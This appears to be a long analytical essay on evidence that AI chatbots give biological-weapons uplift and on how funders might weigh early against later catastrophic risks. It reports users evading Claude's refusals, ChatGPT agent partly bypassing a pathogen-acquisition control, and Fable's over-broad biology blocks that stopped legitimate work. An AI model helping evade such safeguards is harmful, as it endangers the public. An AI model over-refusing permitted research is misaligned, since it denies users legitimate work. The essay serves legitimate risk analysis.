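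Trials with a control group address the guesswork. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven leading AI companies to have run such a trial by July 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without an unsafeguarded version of Anthropic's model, Claude. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. With groups that small, one or two talented people can shift the average. A plan that earns a high mark may also fail in practice, which only a laboratory trial can show.

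### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Together the tasks modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot replicate as a safe stand-in. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, had the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The judges did not know which group each participant was in.

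The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did, and five in the internet group.

| Success rate | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, as the designers assumed | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, as experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks, actual | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture task, actual | 68.8% | 55.3% |
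| Cell culture task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The trial had so few successes that its main result is very little evidence either way. One more success in the AI group would have made the counts equal. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial is therefore not proof that chatbots do not help.

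Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated an uplift of about 1.4 for a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helped at all. The estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.3, so there was no sign that small gains on each task multiplied into a large overall gain. This analysis should count for less than a planned one because they turned to it after completion rates proved low, and because it assumes that results on one task are informative about the others.

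The AI group did make more progress within the tasks. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group got that far. The clearest gain was in cell culture, but it was statistically significant only among participants who attended regularly. Leaving out the dropouts weakens the randomised comparison, and with several tasks to test, one is fairly likely to look significant by chance. Overall, the evidence favours a modest benefit for these people with these models and makes a very large one unlikely.

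The trial does not show that AI has made anyone dangerous either. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, and their tasks were simpler than the real ones and never had to be combined into a single project. A real group would have to set up its own laboratory, get the materials and combine the harder tasks, though it might also be more motivated, have longer than eight weeks and include someone with training. Across both groups, about one novice in 17 completed the core tasks, so a few untrained people could do this part of the work even without AI.

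### Results that age quickly

The participants began with the models available in June 2025. They gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the study ended, and the paper appeared in February 2026. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

The delay would matter less if the main obstacle had been poor manual skill, which a better chatbot can't fix. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, investigated this by reading the AI group's conversations and notebooks. In one of the core tasks, participants first chose materials and a method on a computer. According to the original records, 56 participants had asked for the right materials and 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most people failed in the hands-on part. But many had asked for several materials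 and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41% rather than 21%.

If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That is close to the most that better advice alone could have done for them, because the 29 may also have been more careful workers and the rest might have failed at the bench anyway. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice on this choice and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A repeat of the trial with current models could therefore show more uplift, but nobody appears to have published one yet.

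Laboratory trials are probably too slow to inform the decision to release a particular model, though they can help assessors interpret faster tests. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it on computer-based problems, but perhaps 1.4 times as successful in the laboratory. A fourfold gain on a new test therefore does not necessarily mean a fourfold gain in dangerous ability. The gap may shrink as models make fewer mistakes, so somebody has to repeat the laboratory trial from time to time.

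### What developers counted as enough evidence

Developers have had to decide before such evidence existed. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. A model is "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) noted that this was the first OpenAI product to get the label. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent met the definition. It said it applied the label anyway because earlier models were already close, and a series of small improvements could together be enough to meet the definition even if none looked important alone. OpenAI took the same approach to GPT-5.

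A simple calculation shows why this can be sensible. Let C be the cost of a safeguard and L the expected harm it would prevent if the model is dangerous. The safeguard is worth having if the probability that the model is dangerous is greater than C/L. To use invented figures, if blocking some biology requests costs $50 million in delayed research and would prevent $5 billion of expected harm from a dangerous model, the block is worth having at any probability above 1%. When L is that much larger than C, a developer doesn't need proof that the model is dangerous. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit NTI, which works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's decision as the kind of precaution that emerging technologies require.

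Anthropic used similar reasoning in 2025. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous uplift, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), and released the model under stricter safeguards. Its 2026 system cards use two thresholds:

- CB-1 concerns help with making chemical or biological weapons that already exist. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, records that Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed this threshold because it could provide specific, actionable information of value even to experts.
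- CB-2 concerns novel weapons. To cross it, a model would have to replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team needs to design and deploy one.

In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the decision about CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors. Anthropic also placed the later Claude Opus 5 above CB-1 and below CB-2. Its assessment of the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 was milder. It considered the help that model could give to people who could not otherwise make such weapons limited, though uncertain.

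The burden of proof seems to differ between these decisions. For known weapons, both companies added safeguards because they could not rule out the danger. For novel weapons, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below the threshold while acknowledging serious doubt. A company that applied the 2025 standard consistently would have to ask whether it could rule out CB-2.

Anthropic has also changed the wording of CB-2. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic replaced a definition about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" with one about whether a model could substitute for world-leading specialists through the whole development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but helping a team is easier than replacing its best scientist. A model that can "significantly uplift" a well-resourced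 group sounds closer to the old definition than to the new one.

MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence behind the CB-2 decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, pointed out that the decision depends heavily on tests that people have to run. These tests are probably better than exams at showing whether a model can replace an expert, but they take time. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026, so the results of each round of testing soon apply to an older model.

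Anthropic releases its strongest model in two forms, according to its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1. Fable is for general use and has extra restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has fewer restrictions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that too many harmless requests were triggering Fable's biology blocks, so by August the company had cut them by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology.

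In November, Fable 5.2 cut biology blocks by about another 40% compared with 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It still blocks most biology research tasks and passes those requests to a weaker model, but organisations can apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the earlier blocks stopped a lot of legitimate work for little gain in safety, and the company could correct the error within months.

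### Designing a pathogen and making one

Chatbots are only one kind of AI that matters here. Scientists also use specialised tools that predict or design proteins and other biological molecules. National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) assessed these tools for the US Department of Defense and left chatbots out of its scope, so its conclusions should not settle the argument about novices. The committee considered three harmful uses:

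| Use | What the tools could do in early 2025 | Likely scale |
|---|---|---|
| Designing toxins and other simple molecules | Already possible | Local, rather than epidemic |
| Making an existing pathogen more harmful | Can model a few specific features; data too poor for more | Potentially epidemic or pandemic |
| Designing a new virus from scratch | Not possible; no suitable training data known | Potentially epidemic or pandemic |

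The pattern is fairly reassuring because the tools were weakest where the possible harm was greatest. The committee gave two main reasons. First, protein-design tools were trained on a large, standardised public collection of structures, but no comparable collection links viruses' genetic sequences to how they spread or cause disease. Second, a design still has to be produced and tested, and better design software does not speed up those steps. The National Academies added that automated laboratories could change this.

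The committee recommended an "if-then" strategy rather than trying to predict when the tools would improve. Agencies would watch for particular developments and respond to each with a planned assessment. New datasets would provide the earliest warning, since someone has to collect the data before a model can learn from it. For example, if a dataset appeared that clearly linked viral sequences to virulence, agencies would test whether AI models could use it.

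One of the committee's examples may already need attention. The committee said agencies should assess the risk of weapons development if a model could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate. Stanford University and the Arc Institute have since used AI to design complete virus genomes, and Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that 16 of the designs worked. These viruses infect bacteria, so they do not show that AI can design a virus that spreads between people, and the data problem remains for that task. But the committee's statement that no tool could design a new virus is out of date as a general claim, and citing it accurately now requires giving its date and specifying the kind of virus.

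### Materials, skill and intent

Many experts think the attention to AI misses the real obstacles. Brendan Walker-Munro, a security researcher at Southern Cross University in Australia, distinguishes having the recipe for a weapon from being able to make it, as reported in Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*. The article puts the cost of the necessary equipment and materials at tens of thousands of dollars. Few people want to cause mass death, and those who do would need money, a place to work and skills that usually come from practice.

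In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) say the argument about skill treats very different abilities as one. They accept that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience, but say that people can learn basic techniques within weeks and that the simplest routes to misuse need only foundational skills. They note that US universities award over 130,000 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences a year, and that 7,500 students a year compete to engineer biological systems.

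The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the novices without AI managed the cell culture task, which supports Jia and colleagues, since the designers had expected the task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. But very few novices in either group completed all the core tasks, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words. Succeeding at several tasks in a row was evidently much harder than any one basic technique. SecureBio was also involved in the reanalysis that blamed wrong advice, so its two articles should not count as independent support for each other.

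The trial cannot test the argument about materials, because Hong and colleagues supplied them. A cost of tens of thousands of dollars would stop many individuals but not an organised group with funds. Controls on who can buy dangerous material are probably the stronger barrier, but AI may weaken them too. In one of SecureBio's computer exercises, ChatGPT agent partly succeeded in getting round a control on obtaining a pathogen. The National Academies also warned that redesigned toxins could escape the checks that companies make on orders for synthetic DNA, and called for research into better checks. Unlike a chatbot filter, these checks apply whichever model the buyer used, including one downloaded and run in private.

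Intent is the hardest of the three to measure. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself, so for now the intent has to come from people. Police in India investigated an alleged plot in which a doctor and others used chatbots and AI search tools to look for ways to make ricin, a deadly toxin. According to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, it is unclear whether the AI helped them.

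Anthropic's own reports of misuse concern a different group, scientists. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company said it had stopped some of them from using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". There were five cases, and some users had found ways round the restrictions after Claude refused their first requests. But the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that the company's report described the users as working scientists and did not claim they meant harm. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so a developer that sees only the requests may be unable to tell defensive research from the early stages of a weapons programme.

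These users already had training and probably laboratories, so the obstacles that sceptics describe would hardly have slowed them. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London, says that in such cases AI amplifies expertise rather than replacing it. The experts Digi24 cites consider this the more immediate risk. Hong and colleagues could not measure that risk because they excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

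## Weighing an early risk against a larger later one

Engineered pathogens could become easier to make within a few years. Atomically precise manufacturing, if it is possible at all, is probably further off but might do more damage. A funder who can pay for only one team has to choose between them. That choice depends on how large each harm would be, when it would arrive, how much work done today would help, and how many other people will start working on the problem before then.

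### Work that should start early and work that can wait

The philosopher Toby Ord explained in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project why an hour of work on a distant risk can be worth far more in one year than in another. One of his five considerations, which he calls nearsightedness, favours waiting because the further away a risk is, the less we can tell about its form, its likelihood and what would help against it. Someone who spends a decade making AI safer might later learn that another danger mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

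The other four favour starting early:

- Course setting means finding out that a field is heading in the wrong direction and turning it. The earlier the turn, the less effort goes to waste.
- Self-improvement means lasting gains in what a person or organisation can do, such as a degree or political influence. People who train early have more years in which to use the training.
- Growth means using labour now to have more of it later. Ord guessed that an hour spent building a movement could yield a hundred hours of later work, at least until the people who are easiest to persuade have joined. He also warned that a movement which grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.
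- Serial depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure about this one, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most.

Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most direct work on particular risks until later. Nearsightedness is less of a problem for money, influence and trained people than for other resources, because they can be redirected. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, or that gives a subject enough academic standing to attract other researchers.

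On this view, finding out whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible is good early work because the answer would redirect the other work. It is too early to design a defence against Drexler's specific nanofactory, because Snodin thought the technology would probably look different if it arrived by 2040. Developing lamps that inactivate airborne microbes is also direct work, but it suffers much less from nearsightedness because the lamps would be useful whichever microbe appears.

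80,000 Hours' *Even if we can't lower catastrophic risks now, we should do something* makes a similar case by imagining a 2050 memo warning that smarter-than-human AI is five years away. Nobody could then quickly produce security experts with good contacts, effective controls on weapons proliferation or intelligence agencies that forecast well, because these take decades to develop.

Ord's advice depends on having those decades. In 2014 he relied on a survey of experts whose median date for human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. By August 2026, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Ord's own median for transformative AI was 2038, and he could not rule out its arrival within nine months. That leaves about 12 years instead of 25 to 35. By his estimate, a programme that takes 20 years to produce results would now probably come too late. He wants governments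 to hedge against early AI while also building the institutions and treaties that may need many years.

### Two models that disagree

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put several of these considerations into a formula. He compared safety work for human-level AI arriving within 20 years with safety work for its arrival in 20 to 70 years. Nearly everyone he knew of thought the later period much more likely, so he asked whether work on the earlier scenario could still be the better choice.

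The value of a little extra work on a problem is the chance p that people will face the problem, multiplied by the chance m that the extra work solves it. The second factor depends on how much work other people do. When nobody knows whether a problem needs ten person-years or ten thousand, each doubling of the total work r is about as likely to bring success as the one before. Returns are therefore logarithmic, and each extra unit adds an amount proportional to 1/r. Cotton-Barratt then multiplies by n, the relevance of work done today, to allow for nearsightedness. This makes m proportional to n/r, and the value of early work relative to late work is

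$$\frac{v_{\text{early}}}{v_{\text{late}}} = \frac{p_{\text{early}}}{p_{\text{late}}} \times \frac{n_{\text{early}}}{n_{\text{late}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{late}}}{r_{\text{early}}}$$

The last ratio is inverted because an extra unit of work adds less to a problem that will receive a lot of work. The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. By these estimates, early work is about three times as valuable, even though the early scenario is less than a quarter as likely.

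This model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted that, so he built a second model with the opposite assumption. Here work attracts more work, and the total on each problem grows exponentially until the deadline. If someone raises the total so far by 1%, it stays 1% higher than it would have been. With logarithmic returns, a total that is 1% higher adds the same chance of success whether the deadline is in 10 years or 50. One unit of work is a larger percentage of a small field than of a large one, so what counts is the work h that people have already done:

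$$\frac{v_{\text{early}}}{v_{\text{late}}} = \frac{p_{\text{early}}}{p_{\text{late}}} \times \frac{h_{\text{late}}}{h_{\text{early}}} = 0.22 \times 3 = 0.66$$

In the second model, work on the later risk is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one. The ranking reverses because this model assumes that today's work on the later risk helps to recruit future researchers, so their number no longer reduces its value. In the first model, today's work is only a small addition to theirs.

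The table shows how much each result changes when one estimate varies and the others stay at their medians. A result above 1 favours early work.

| Estimate | Median | Range | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early ÷ late | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 | 2.6–25.5 | 0.51–5.1 |
| Relevance of present work, early ÷ late | 1.5 | 0.5–3 | 1.1–6.6 | not used |
| Total work by the deadline, late ÷ early | 10 | 1.4–30 | 0.46–9.9 | not used |
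| Work already done, late ÷ early | 3 | 1–10 | not used | 0.22–2.2 |

The first model's result ranges from 0.12 with all the lowest figures to 153 with all the highest, although perhaps nobody held either combination. There were only eight estimates of the probability ratio and five of each of the others. Cotton-Barratt said that swapping one person's estimates for another's might reverse the conclusion. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the models, so neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude better than the other. He took the results as a weak reason to do more early work.

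These estimates describe AI safety in 2015, so they are out of date even for AI and should not be reused for pathogens or drones. If the two scenarios were equally likely and nothing else had changed, the models would give 15 and 3, both of which favour early work. But the amount of work on each scenario has surely changed too.

The formulas are more durable. In an appendix, Cotton-Barratt applies them to any two existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects. If the dangers differ in size, a funder can multiply by the ratio of the harms. With the 2015 medians, the late danger takes priority under the first model if it is more than 3.3 times as harmful as the early one. Under the second model, the late danger takes priority unless the early one is more than 1.5 times as harmful.

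The formula requires the average of 1/r, which is not the same as 1 divided by the average of r. If a danger is equally likely to attract 100 or 10,000 person-years of work, the average is 5,050, but an extra unit of work is worth as much as if the total were certain to be 198. The possibility that almost nobody else will work on the danger therefore matters a great deal, and it is quite real for obscure technologies.

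People still disagree about the 2015 question. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, splits it into the probability of each scenario and the impact of work if that scenario happens. The forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, points out that some work for later scenarios can't be delayed without loss, and that work aimed at early scenarios builds a research community that can move to other problems if AI takes longer. A commenter on Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* thinks most people should still concentrate on early scenarios, partly because it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less.

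*Timelines to what*, a forum post from June 2026, weights work by when the critical period comes: 3 if it comes before 2029, 1 if between 2029 and 2036, and 1/3 if later. The post says that these weights are quite possibly "totally wrong". If the three periods had probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, the weights would give the first period 56% of a funder's attention and the last only 16%.

If a danger has a 1% chance of arriving soon, the people who prepare for it will look foolish in hindsight 99 times out of 100. With better understanding, the true chance may seem to have been zero all along. Cotton-Barratt suspected that this puts people off working on early scenarios more than it should.

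### The cost of starting later

Neither model includes the lead time of a defence. Let q be the hazard rate, L the lead time and D the number of years by which people delay the start. If the hazard is constant, the chance that the catastrophe happens before the defence is ready is

$$1 - (1-q)^{L+D}$$

The table applies this to two hypothetical dangers: a distant one whose defence takes a long time to prepare, and an imminent one whose defence can be prepared quickly.

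| Invented figures | Remote danger | Imminent danger |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly hazard | 2% | 20% |
| Lead time of the defence | 8 years | 2 years |
| Chance of being caught unprepared, starting now | 14.9% | 36.0% |
| The same, starting in 5 years | 23.1% | 79.0% |
| Added by the delay | 8.2 points | 43.0 points |
| Expected deaths added if the event kills 1 million | 82,000 | 430,000 |

If both dangers would kill the same number of people, delaying work on the imminent one would add 5.3 times as many expected deaths. If the imminent danger would kill one million people, the team should therefore start with it unless the remote danger would kill more than about 5.3 million. If the remote danger would kill ten million, delaying work on it would add about 817,000 expected deaths, more than delaying work on the imminent danger would, so the team should start with the remote one.

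The five-year delay is an assumption, and a team that builds the defences one after the other faces different delays. Building the quick defence first delays the slow one by two years and adds 3.4 points to the remote danger, while building the slow defence first delays the quick one by eight years and adds 53 points to the imminent danger. The remote catastrophe would have to be about 16 times as deadly as the imminent one to justify building the slow defence first. Short jobs delay other work less, which is a good reason to do them first even when a later danger is several times larger.

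With a constant hazard, a longer lead time makes an early start less urgent, because a delay matters only if the catastrophe falls between the two possible completion dates. If the defence against the imminent danger took eight years instead of two, a five-year delay would add only 11 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, since it would most likely have happened before either date.

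Assuming a constant hazard suits dangers that already exist. For a technology that nobody has built, the hazard is zero until it arrives. Suppose it arrives in exactly ten years and then carries a hazard of 10% a year. A defence that takes two years to build can start five years late and still be ready in time. A defence that takes eight years, started equally late, would be ready three years after the technology arrives, with a 27% chance that the catastrophe has already happened. Here the long lead time does make the work urgent. Most of the technologies AI might bring closer have not been built either, but their arrival dates are unknown, so the funder has to average the result over all the possible dates.

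The calculation also assumes that each defence works perfectly once it is ready. If a defence would stop only half of the harm, delaying it adds half as many expected deaths. This can change the ranking when one defence is much more effective than the other.

### What waiting could teach

These figures leave out one benefit of delay, which is that people may know more later. According to 80,000 Hours, starting later could mean knowing what form a new technology takes, what would make it safer and whom to talk to about it. That knowledge is valuable only if it would change what people do. If stockpiling masks is the right choice under every plausible forecast, a better forecast would not help the buyer.

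The two invented dangers show how much a delay would have to teach. Say that a defence begun today has a 50% chance of being the right kind, and that waiting five years raises this to 90%. Over the next 40 years, each choice prevents the catastrophe with the following probability:

| Invented figures | Start now | Wait five years | Improvement needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote danger | 20% | 29% | from 50% to 63% |
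| Imminent danger | 32% | 19% | impossible |

Waiting is better for the remote danger and clearly worse for the imminent one. A five-year wait on the imminent danger would be justified only if the new information tripled the chance of choosing correctly, which is impossible if that chance is already above a third.

A funder can often avoid the choice by starting on one defence now and switching if the first guess is wrong. In five years, that funder will have the same information as one who waited, and may already have most of the right defence. If the guess was wrong, the funder loses the money spent on the wrong defence. This approach doesn't work when the first step is hard to reverse, such as signing a treaty or publishing how to build a weapon.

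Some information comes only from doing the work. However long people wait, they won't learn whether protein machinery can build a stiff component unless someone tries it. Anyone who proposes waiting should therefore say what they expect to learn, when, and from whom.

### How experts ranked AI risks in 2025

All these calculations need estimates of the probability and size of a harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, collected such estimates from 272 experts in 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The study had three rounds, and 214 people completed all of them.

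For each of 24 risks within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Level 5, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to things such as democracy. They did this twice, first assuming no new safeguards and then assuming practical, cost-effective ones.

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | The same with safeguards |
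|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order within this list means little. Only 0.05 points of severity separate the first risk from the fifth. The 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1% to 27.5%, includes the central estimates for all the others except false information. The experts also didn't agree on what worried them most. When each could choose three top concerns from the full list, only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

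Mean severity also doesn't measure expected harm, because the levels are not evenly spaced. Level 3 covers up to 99 deaths, level 4 up to a million, and level 5 anything above that. A danger certain to kill 100,000 people would score 4. One with a 75% chance of killing 50 people and a 25% chance of killing 10 million would score only 3.5, although its expected deaths are 25 times as high. The chance of catastrophe is the better column for comparing large dangers, although it also puts a million deaths and a billion in the same category.

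We can't use the survey to choose between pathogens and nanofactories, because it puts malware, biological weapons and autonomous weapons into one category, and its five-year horizon leaves out anything likely to arrive later. Its probabilities may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that the panellists study AI risk and have no record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their peers. Forecasting tournaments gave probabilities of 0.01–0.35% by 2030, but mostly for far deadlier events, so the figures are hard to compare.

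### Precaution and tiny probabilities

Every ranking so far has used expected value, which is probability multiplied by harm. This makes trade-offs explicit, but it needs probabilities that people may have more or less invented. The best-known alternative is the precautionary principle. In the mild form that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Someone who calculates expected value can accept this, since even a 10% chance of a million deaths is worth acting on.

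Stronger forms of the precautionary principle forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. This can rule out every option, because defences may be dangerous too. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, gives the example of technology for deflecting asteroids. It could prevent an impact, but someone could also use it to steer an asteroid towards Earth, and Ord is among those who think research on it is a bad idea. A strict precautionary rule would forbid both building the system and leaving the planet undefended. Choosing between them means comparing the two risks, which still requires estimating their probabilities.

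Another version sets a limit and requires action whenever the risk goes above it. Saeri and colleagues write that many frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". The two they cite come from American agencies that manage dams, where engineers have failure records to work from. A limit is easy to apply and harder to argue away than a cost-benefit estimate. But this one would not require action on the remote danger in the example above, however many people it might kill, because the chance of it happening within five years is 9.6%. Over the eight years its defence takes to build, the chance is 14.9%. A limit works better if the period it covers is at least as long as the lead time.

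Expected value has the opposite weakness, because a large enough harm can dominate the comparison however unlikely it is. A one-in-ten-billion chance of destroying a future of 10 million billion lives counts as a million expected deaths, so it would outweigh a 10% chance of killing a million people next year, which counts as 100,000. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for this willingness to let tiny chances of vast stakes settle a decision, and many people regard it as a reason to ignore probabilities below some limit.

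Ignoring tiny probabilities also causes problems. A thousand separate routes to disaster, each with a one-in-a-million chance, add up to one in a thousand, so an assessor could dismiss a danger by splitting it into enough routes. Any limit below which probabilities are ignored therefore has to apply to the danger as a whole, and it would then exclude less than one might think. Snodin's estimate of a 1–2% chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2040 without transformative AI first is small but not tiny. The chance that one more researcher makes the difference is often tiny, but a rule that ignored chances that small would also imply that most people shouldn't vote.

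A more useful safeguard against fanaticism is to check whether a ranking stays the same when only people alive today count. If pathogen work comes first on that basis, a funder can support it without taking a view on the far future. If nanotechnology comes first only because of people who might live in a million years, the funder should know that the choice depends on them.

### When other dangers remain

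People often assume that the more danger humanity is in, the more valuable it is to reduce any part of it. David Thorstad argues that for existential risks the reverse may be true. He starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century of human life has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

$$v\,\frac{1-r}{r}$$

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

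Suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk. The gain is always fv, so cutting the risk from 20% to 10% is worth the same half century as cutting it from 2% to 1%. The first cut removes ten times as many percentage points, but it protects a future about a tenth as long. If the work instead removes a fixed number of points, it is worth less when the risk is higher, because the future it protects is shorter. Removing one point is worth half a century when the total risk is 2%, and a twentieth of a century when it is 20%. In *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, Mathers (2025) summarises the argument by saying that blocking one extinction risk may leave others that would end humanity anyway.

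Thorstad thinks the best way to avoid this conclusion is to claim that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level, a claim he calls the time of perils hypothesis. The table, from a revised version of his paper, *High risk, low reward*, shows the value in centuries of human life of removing a tenth of this century's risk, if the risk is 20% per century until the perilous period ends.

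| Risk per century afterwards | Period lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The work has enormous value only in the bottom left corner. Thorstad compares this to the situation of a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, that person should do almost anything to survive it, but if it lasts a year, the person has almost no chance of surviving and it makes more sense to enjoy the time left.

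Thorstad then examines three reasons to expect a short perilous period: that humanity will become wiser, that richer societies will spend more on safety, and that people will settle other planets. He finds none of them strong enough. Settlement, for example, protects against asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk at one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI ends the danger. That is a large omission for the technologies discussed here, because if AI compresses a century of discoveries into a decade, humanity might get through the dangerous ones within a lifetime.

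*Extinction risk and longtermism* objects mainly to the assumption that risk is constant. Some risks, such as nuclear war, recur every year for as long as the weapons exist. Others come from transitions that humanity either survives or doesn't, and some suspected dangers may turn out to be impossible and so never have posed any risk. The essay gives a 5–10% chance that something secures humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why the figure wasn't 0.5% or 50%, the reply was that it is a subjective judgement.

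Uncertainty about the risk also weakens Thorstad's argument. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction is either 0.1% or 0.01%, and both are equally likely. At the average rate of 0.055%, humanity would have a 6% chance of lasting 5,000 years. The correct method is to average the two survival chances, which gives 31%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the risk is low. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes the related point that his conclusion holds only if the chance of ever bringing the risk close to zero is extremely small.

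These replies show that a long future is more likely than the simple model implies. They don't remove the dependence of one risk on the others, and they rest partly on a guess of 5–10% that is no firmer than the numbers Thorstad questions. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), Thorstad also argues that three errors inflate the usual estimates of the value of work to reduce existential risk.

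The argument matters much less for catastrophes that would leave most people alive. An extinction risk of 20% per century is about 0.22% a year, which takes only about 4% off the expected remaining life of someone who would otherwise live another 40 years. Saving a million people from a pathogen is therefore worth nearly as much at that level of risk as it would be with no risk of extinction. Thorstad himself accepts that benefits to people alive today may be enough to justify some work on existential risks.

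When an early and a late danger could each cause extinction, removing one makes it more valuable to remove the other. If each has a 50% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving both is 25%. Removing one raises that to 50%, a gain of 25 percentage points, and removing the other as well raises it to 100%, a gain of 50. Preparing for the late danger is therefore worth twice as much to a funder who is confident that others will deal with the early one as to a funder who expects the early one to remain.

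## Judging whether extra work would help

Preparing for a danger is worth more when few others will do it and when it has a real chance of working. Both conditions are harder to judge than they look. Mirror bacteria are a good test case because almost nobody was working on the danger before December 2024, and several governments and international bodies have taken it up since.

### Counting people, money and future work

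An assessor usually starts measuring neglectedness by counting people in full-time equivalents, so a scientist who spends one day a week on the problem counts as a fifth of a person. The count should include only people trying to reduce the danger, because those who develop the technology for other reasons affect when it arrives but don't make anyone better prepared.

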